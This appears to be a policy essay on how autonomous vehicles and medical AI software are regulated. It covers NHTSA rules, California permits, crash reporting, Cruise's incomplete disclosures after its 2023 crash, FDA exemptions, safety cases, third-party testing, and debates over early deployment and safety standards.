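NHTSA is removing old equipment requirements faster than it is writing requirements for how automated vehicles drive. It started work on eight sets of rule changes in a year, and the existing standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). In June 2026 it proposed requiring a brake pedal only in cars with manual controls, though every car would still have to stop within the existing distances. The same day, it withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary program to evaluate automated vehicles and make their safety more transparent (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In October it proposed easing some lighting rules and setting a standard for optional cyan lamps that identify a self-driving car, according to Legal 500's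 *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

The government also plans rules on how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). This work is at an early stage. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for performance standards. A list of planned regulations on the Office of Management and Budget's website includes a rule on testing driving skills, but the first step is only to ask the public how to assess those skills.

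Congress could move faster, but it has been debating self-driving cars for years. The House passed a bill on them in 2017, and the Senate never approved it. In July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was still asking Congress to lift the limits on exempt vehicles and create a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws. In the letter, quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), he also asked for mandatory safety management systems (organised procedures for finding and reducing risks) and for national data sharing.

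### State permits

States and cities currently decide whether a driverless service needs permission to operate. Washington, D.C., allows testing only with a human safety driver. A bill there would have permitted up to 800 driverless vehicles and could have led to passenger services by 2028, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026). The bill stalled in committee in November 2026 amid concern about drivers' jobs (Collins, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, 2026).

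California has one of the more demanding permit systems for self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The state has considerable power over companies because it can suspend their permits without first proving a defect in court.

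For years, the main formal power of California's Department of Motor Vehicles was to suspend a permit, a drastic response to a limited problem. When a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 let the department impose targeted restrictions, such as limits on the number of cars or where they operate. Its November order keeping Waymo off freeways was one such restriction.

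### Crash reports

Most federal information about driverless cars comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. It requires companies to report crashes in which automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At first, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten days. They reported less serious driverless crashes monthly.

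NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report minor driverless crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, or driver-assistance crashes where the only notable result is that a vehicle needs towing. Regulators probably lose little useful information about driverless cars, since many of Waymo's reports describe bumps that barely changed either vehicle's speed. The towing exemption is a greater loss, because a crash can leave a car too damaged to drive even if nobody goes to hospital and no airbag deploys.

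Neither version requires companies to report how far their cars drove. So NHTSA can use the reports to find and investigate clusters of similar crashes, but not to compare companies' crash rates.

The order also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, which NHTSA began investigating only after a news report. The agency can demand more information, but only once it has reason to suspect a problem.

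### What Cruise showed regulators

Cruise reported a serious crash in 2023 but left out the most important part. The crash happened in San Francisco on the evening of October 2, less than two months after the Public Utilities Commission approved paid driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. The human driver fled.

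The Cruise car then started moving again. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull over. Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, but the software had not detected where the woman was. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had seen only video that ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported that employees had tried to play the full video in the meetings, but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud,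 although more than 100 employees knew about it by then.

Cruise's lawyers found no evidence of a plan to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Their findings call for caution because Cruise was their client, though they did criticize the company. Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging, which an internet failure cannot explain.

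California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later and recalled 950 cars in November to change how they responded after a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. Three penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
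| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution if Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market, so the crash was probably not the only reason. But Cruise did not carry the public in driverless cars after October 2023.

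The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for General Motors. Losing the permits cost far more, which suggests that the power to stop a service deters companies more than fines do. But regulators need information to use that power. California let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash, while the company held a recording that showed what its software had done. If companies had been required to send regulators the complete, unedited recording of any crash with an injury, the meetings would have mattered much less.

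### Medical software outside the rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, can review software before release if the software counts as a device. Congress narrowed that category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions falls outside it if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
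2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The reasoning is that a doctor who can check the advice acts as the safeguard. A product like Watson for Oncology would meet the first three conditions fairly easily, since staff typed in a patient's details and doctors received a list of treatments. It is doubtful that it would meet the fourth, because IBM kept the scoring method confidential. A doctor could read the attached articles without learning why one treatment was marked green and another yellow.

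In September 2022, the FDA published guidance that interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software would generally count as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation, gave a risk score for a particular disease, or was meant for urgent decisions. The agency was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, which is stronger when people have little time. It also expected developers to describe their methods, data and testing in plain language. IBM had agreed to sell the Watson Health business eight months earlier, so this approach was never tested on Watson for Oncology.

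The FDA loosened the guidance in January 2026 and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes the reason developers had under the older guidance to add inferior options to a list. But a doctor who sees one answer has less prompting to consider another, and the software itself may determine whether only one option appears appropriate.

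Both versions depend on doctors doing the checking that the law makes possible, and the Watson experiment with less experienced oncologists gives some reason to doubt that they always will. Large language models make the fourth condition harder to judge because they can write a convincing explanation of their advice, with references, that may not describe the calculation that produced it.

The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, but a chatbot for the public is a medical device only if its developer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Regulators judge intent largely from the company's claims, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The risk, however, comes from how people use the product, and someone who asks whether to go to hospital tonight may follow the reply despite the disclaimer.

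Medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. This duty doesn't apply to exempt software or to a chatbot that isn't a device. If a man with ketoacidosis stayed home because of a chatbot's advice and died, nobody would have to report the conversation to the FDA, and his doctors might never know about it. The 2016 law lets the agency end the exemption for a type of software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but officials will struggle to find evidence of that risk without reports.

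### Safety cases

A safety case would give regulators a company's reasoning and evidence before release. The company starts with a main claim, such as "these cars are acceptably safe in Phoenix", and breaks it into smaller claims that it can support with tests, simulations or road data. It also lists the assumptions each claim depends on.

Those assumptions are often the part of a safety case most useful to a regulator. Waymo's cars asked remote staff about dark traffic signals, which was safe only if staff could answer quickly. If a safety case had stated this as "no more than 60 requests arrive per minute", a regulator could have asked what would happen in a citywide blackout. A safety case for a medical chatbot would have to assume that users mention their important symptoms, and the Oxford trial shows that this assumption can fail badly.

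The company writes its own safety case and has a strong incentive to find it convincing. A weak claim can also go unnoticed among hundreds of good ones. A safety case is therefore valuable mainly if independent experts can challenge it and the company has to revise it when an assumption proves false.

### Incident databases

An incident database collects reports of failures from many companies, which can reveal problems that no single report would. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news stories, contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why such a total can't measure risk. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

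*amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported*

If reports of bad medical advice from chatbots triple in a year, the chatbots may have become three times as dangerous, people may be using them three times as much, or journalists may have started paying attention. Regulators can separate these explanations by collecting exposure data (the amount of use) and making reporting mandatory, so that the effect of press attention stays fairly stable.

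California requires companies that test self-driving cars there to report collisions, and it records how many miles the cars drive. By contrast, the AI Incident Database had only 75 incidents involving automated vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, and the average delay before a report was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues found that statistical models alone were not enough to reliably determine from such data whether a risk was growing. They propose that expert panels classify each type of incident by stage, as health agencies do in an epidemic, with labels such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated".

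The quality of these judgements would still depend on the exposure data. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the researchers had to estimate use from the popularity of software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Chatbot companies could provide much better data, such as the number of health conversations each month, without revealing what anyone said.

### Third-party tests

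An independent organisation can also test a system, which makes regulators less dependent on the company's account. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, at Mcity, a University of Michigan test facility, using a simulation of the facility's roads.

The first part resembled a driving test with 14 skills. The researchers varied the speeds and distances in each situation and used data on human drivers to judge how hard each case was. They ran every case three times, and a single collision meant failure. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. The table shows some of the results.

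| Situation | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Someone crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Right turn | 37 | 32.4% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Someone crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

The last situation is similar to the one in which Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

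The second part estimated a crash rate without billions of miles of driving. The simulator made dangerous behaviour by other road users much more common than in real traffic, then corrected for this by giving each event a weight:

*weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the test*

If the simulator makes a dangerous lane change 1,000 times as common, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. Autoware's estimated rate was about one crash every 330 miles, compared with one every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. The test also showed that the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

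These results show that the method can identify a poor driver, but not that it can distinguish a good system from an excellent one. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. The simulation covered only daytime driving in good weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The track tests with real cars were only a demonstration. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving passed both skills it attempted.

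The 14 skills came mostly from common types of crash, so a system could pass tests of all 14 and still drive past a stopped school bus. A testing body could add situations from incident reports, but it should keep some of them secret. Companies that know every test in advance can tune their software to pass, as chatbot developers do with popular benchmarks.

Chatbots are easier for outsiders to test because anyone can send them questions, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with ChatGPT Health. A regulator could require a similar test before launch, with real people asking the questions, and repeat it whenever the developer changed the model.

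## Whether to deploy before safety is proven

Nobody can prove that a driverless car kills fewer people than human drivers do until it has driven hundreds of millions of miles, so someone has to decide whether to let it carry the public before then. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study, made the best-known case for deploying early. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

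1. Human drivers kill a great many people, more than 37,000 in the United States in 2016.
2. A car that is only slightly safer than the average driver saves lives as soon as people start using it.
3. Automated cars improve faster when they drive more, because developers use experience of different roads and weather to train the software.
4. New cars take decades to replace old ones, so a late start means fewer safe cars on the road for a long time.
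5. So waiting until the cars are nearly perfect costs lives.

### Where the lives in the model come from

RAND's model compares yearly road deaths with and without automated cars. The user chooses how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how quickly automated cars will spread and improve, and whether they will make people travel more. Kalra and Groves (2017) point out in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict any of these things. It only calculates what follows from the user's assumptions.

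The RAND report "The Enemy of Good" compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never saved more lives in the long run, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release also saved more lives in the short run under most assumptions.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. They are 90 percent safer by 2035, drive 80 percent of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more and adopt them in 30 years instead of 40, but the cars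 save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

A simpler calculation shows where these savings come from. The number of lives saved each year is

*deaths without the cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in the death rate*

The table assumes 37,000 deaths a year without the cars, with adoption and improvement both rising in a straight line. The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because travel also grows each year in RAND's first scenario, but the ratio between the first two rows is almost the same.

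| Release | Safety compared with the average driver | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% better, rising to 90% better by 2035 | 777,000 |
| 2040 | 90% better from the start | 400,000 |
| 2020 | 10% better, with no improvement | 89,000 |
| 2020 | 10% worse, rising to 90% better by 2035 | 771,000 |
| 2020 | 10% worse, with no improvement | −89,000 |

The cars' safety at release hardly affects the total number of lives saved, because so few people use them at first. Almost all the lives are saved decades later, when the cars are much safer and much more common. If the cars never improved, releasing them early would save far fewer lives than waiting for safer ones.

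The fourth row is uncomfortable for supporters of early release, because the same arithmetic implies that a government should approve a car that is more dangerous than human drivers, as long as the car will improve. About 28 more people would die in the first 18 months, but the car would later save hundreds of thousands. Kalra and Groves didn't propose this, and few people would accept it, which suggests that the total number of lives saved is not all that matters.

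When the study appeared, Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

### Whether the first cars are safer and will improve

A regulator can't tell whether a new car is 10 percent safer than the average driver. Proving such a small reduction in deaths would take more than 40 billion miles of driving, by the method in Kalra's earlier work with Paddock. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted method for measuring when a car had reached a given level of safety. In practice, a rule that allowed slightly safer cars would also allow some that were slightly less safe than the average driver.

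The best answer is to expand gradually. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A new system twice as dangerous would have about 23 injury crashes in 3 million miles instead of 11. By then, after about a dozen extra injury crashes, the company could be fairly sure something was wrong and withdraw the cars. RAND compared release dates for the whole country, but a company can start in one suburb and ask for more territory as its record grows. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved Waymo's current operating conditions in November 2025, and Waymo then had to file updates with the Public Utilities Commission.

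Gradual expansion is limited because a good record applies only to the conditions in which the company earned it. Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles when its robotaxis started using freeways, but little of that driving could have revealed that the cars would enter closed lanes. Its checks with remote staff worked while the fleet was small but failed in the San Francisco blackout. Conditions on the same street can also change with the hour. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a reprint of a company blog post, contrasts a weekday highway commute with a drive past downtown bars at 2 a.m. on a weekend.

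New software also changes the conditions. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Philip Koopman's suggestion that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. This is practical for injuries, since Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week and could repeat the 3-million-mile check on a tenth of its fleet in about two months. It is impractical for deaths because the whole fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and Waymo updates its software far more often than that.

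Waymo's history also weakens the third premise. Kalra and Groves found that waiting would lead to few additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment, but they thought such improvement implausible. Waymo achieved its low injury-crash rate after driving less than 0.01 percent of the distance Americans drive in a year. It needed some driverless service to do this, but far less than a national rollout. The fourth premise is stronger, since even an excellent car saves few lives until many people use it.

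### Who gains and who takes the risk

Unlike passengers, pedestrians don't choose whether to be exposed to the risks of a robotaxi. If a new fleet prevented 50 injuries a year to people in cars but caused 20 more to pedestrians, there would be 30 fewer injuries overall, but pedestrians would be harmed to make other people safer.

This doesn't seem to have happened with Waymo. *Automated vehicles* (2026), from Britain's Department for Transport, cites Waymo's claims of 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists. If these claims are right, both groups are safer on average. But an average for all pedestrians could hide a higher risk to a small group, such as people repairing freeways at night, and other companies' cars may distribute the risk differently.

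Pedestrians are not asked to consent to human drivers, but they have a say in the laws on licences, speed limits and drunk driving. A government can handle driverless cars in much the same way. It can't get signed consent from every pedestrian, as researchers do from participants in a drug trial, but it can decide through a public process whether to allow the cars, publish the crash data and keep the power to stop the service. Where companies can deploy without approval and keep most of their data private, the claim that the public has agreed is weak.

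Under Britain's draft safety principles, self-driving vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, and should be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists, children and others at greater risk (National Law Review, *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, 2026). In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne describe their law firm's objection that "considerate around" sounds weaker than the standard the law is supposed to set.

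### Backlash, extra driving and other ways to save lives

Early deployment could defeat its own purpose if one terrible crash turned the public against the technology. Kalra told RAND that a backlash might halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes her and Groves as concluding that a middle ground between slightly better and nearly perfect might save the most lives. This conclusion is much more cautious than the argument people usually attribute to them.

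So far, bad crashes have hurt the companies involved more than the industry. Cruise never carried the public in driverless cars again after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, but Waymo kept expanding. Cruise had also failed to tell regulators what happened, so its case doesn't show how the public would treat an honest company after a similar crash.

People seem to expect more of machines. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) reviewed a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half of those asked about human drivers would accept a rate of 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, but half of those asked about automated vehicles would accept only 0.028. The exact figures are unreliable because the researchers had told people that American roads were about four times as safe as they are. But each person was asked about only one kind of vehicle, so the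 gap didn't come from people comparing the two directly.

Cheap and pleasant robotaxis might also lead people to travel more. Koopman told Zipper that countries should count deaths per person instead of per mile. If cars are 10 percent safer per mile, an 11 percent increase in driving cancels the benefit. If they are 80 percent safer, people would have to drive five times as far to cancel it. Extra driving is therefore a serious objection only to releasing cars that are slightly safer.

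Other measures might save more lives sooner. Goodall mentions devices that limit a car's speed or stop a drunk person from driving, neither of which the United States had made compulsory. On RAND's earlier figures, preventing half of the deaths in crashes involving alcohol would save about 7,600 people a year, compared with about 1,700 for driverless cars that were 90 percent safer and drove 5 percent of all miles. A country can do both, and delaying Waymo wouldn't put alcohol locks in cars, but politicians might still use the promise of driverless cars as a reason to put off cheaper measures.

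### Average, careful or as safe as possible

"Safe enough" can mean at least three things, and the lowest standard in this debate is the average driver's crash rate. Goodall describes a car that crashes at this rate as statistically "somewhere between drunk and sober". When insurers' researchers found that Waymo was safer than human drivers, Streetsblog USA (2026) called "safer than humans" merely better than nothing.

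Goodall used data from cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 people to estimate how often a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver would crash. All drivers together had 20.2 crashes per million miles, including bumps that caused no damage, and this model driver would have 13.5, 33 percent fewer. Most of the reduction came from paying attention. Removing drunk driving alone barely changed the rate, because people drive so few of their miles drunk. The gap would probably be wider for fatal crashes, where alcohol matters much more.

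British law sets a middle standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of "careful and competent human drivers", the benchmark courts already apply to people. In June 2026, the Department for Transport proposed setting the standard at that level and no higher. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that extra requirements would delay the cars and their benefits. In workshops, members of the public gave the phrase moderate support but found it somewhat ambiguous. The consultation has closed, and Parliament still has to approve the final text, according to the trade association techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

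The department wants to test behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying signs, instead of setting a maximum crash rate. This is sensible before release, when the vehicles have driven too few miles to measure a crash rate. But the department expects a fleet to be as safe as careful drivers are if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver in the test, and Waymo's school-bus fault is a reason to doubt that.

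The highest standard is the best performance anyone can reasonably achieve. It suits machines that never tire and can look in every direction at once, and it rises as the technology improves. But it's hard to write into law, because a company can nearly always reduce risk a little more by making its cars drive more slowly, until they are too slow to be useful.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), it was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV.

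According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting the child. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so braking cut the energy by almost nine-tenths. Waymo also claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy of an impact at 6 mph.

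The claim is plausible, because people take longer to react and a car covers 25 feet a second at 17 mph. Waymo said the estimate came from a peer-reviewed model, but its announcement didn't include the calculation. More importantly, Waymo compared its car with a human "in this same situation", which seems to mean one also driving at 17 mph.

A slightly lower speed would have made a large difference. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its speeds. For the Waymo this difference was

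*17² − 6² = 253*

The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that braked equally hard over the same distance could have stopped from about 16 mph. Even Waymo's hypothetical human driver, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time from 10 mph. These figures are rough and assume the child would have appeared the same distance ahead.

A careful driver would probably have been going that slowly, given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars that could hide someone. But neither Waymo's account nor NHTSA's summary gives the speed limit or shows how much of this was visible from the car's position. NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28 into whether the car had shown appropriate caution, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

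The car did well by the standard of the average driver. It passed the British standard on reaction but may have failed on anticipation, which the draft principles also require. It almost certainly failed the highest standard, because Waymo could program its cars to drive at 10 mph near schools at drop-off time. Driving at that speed for two 300-foot blocks would add about 17 seconds to a trip.

### Trolley problems

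Public discussion of self-driving ethics has often focused instead on the trolley problem, a philosophers' thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, the question is whether the software should hit a child or swerve into an elderly couple. This dilemma caught on because it is easy to picture and has no comfortable answer. It also seems to raise a new problem, since a human driver would act on reflex while a programmer has to decide in advance.

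The dilemma requires a car that can predict exactly who will die in each case and can't avoid the deaths by braking. Few known failures fit that description. Uber's software failed to predict a pedestrian's path, and Cruise's failed to detect that a woman was under the car. In Santa Monica, the car braked for the only person in its path, but its speed several seconds earlier was questionable. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper that about 95 percent of the situations in which automated vehicles crash or give up control are routine for people.

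Engineers trade small changes in one person's risk against small changes in another's. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic, and a car that slows down near schools delays its passengers. Because these choices come up thousands of times a day, regulators can check them against crash data, which isn't possible for a dilemma that almost never happens.

### When the alternative is no doctor

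The argument for early deployment also applies to medical chatbots. Many people can't see a doctor quickly, or at all, so even imperfect advice might be better than what they have now. If use also improves the chatbots, waiting for proof of safety means more people die.

The first premise is true only in some places. In a village without a clinic, a chatbot that recognises the signs of a heart attack may be the only source of medical advice. But in the Oxford trial, chatbots were no better than people's usual sources at helping them choose the right level of care. Whether early deployment saves lives therefore depends on who uses the chatbot, and a company that releases one everywhere at once can't assume that all its users lack other sources of advice.

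The premise about learning from deployment is weaker for chatbots than for cars. When a Waymo hits something, its sensors record the crash and the company has to report it. But if a chatbot tells someone with ketoacidosis to rest, the conversation ends and the developer can't tell whether the person recovered, went to hospital or died. More use therefore doesn't necessarily reveal the mistakes that matter most.

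The same problem makes the total effect very hard to detect. Roughly 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day. If its advice killed one in a million of them, 40 people would die every day. Those deaths could easily go unnoticed, as could the same number of lives saved.

Chatbot users choose to ask, so consent is less of a problem than it is for pedestrians near self-driving cars. But users can't weigh a risk that nobody has measured, and some ask on behalf of a child.

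Gradual release could help here too, if companies used it to collect evidence. A developer could give people access to a health feature in random order and, with their permission, compare hospital admissions and deaths between those who have it and those still waiting. The Kenyan researchers would have needed 100,000 or more patients for such a comparison, far more than 16 clinics could provide but a small number for a company with millions of users.
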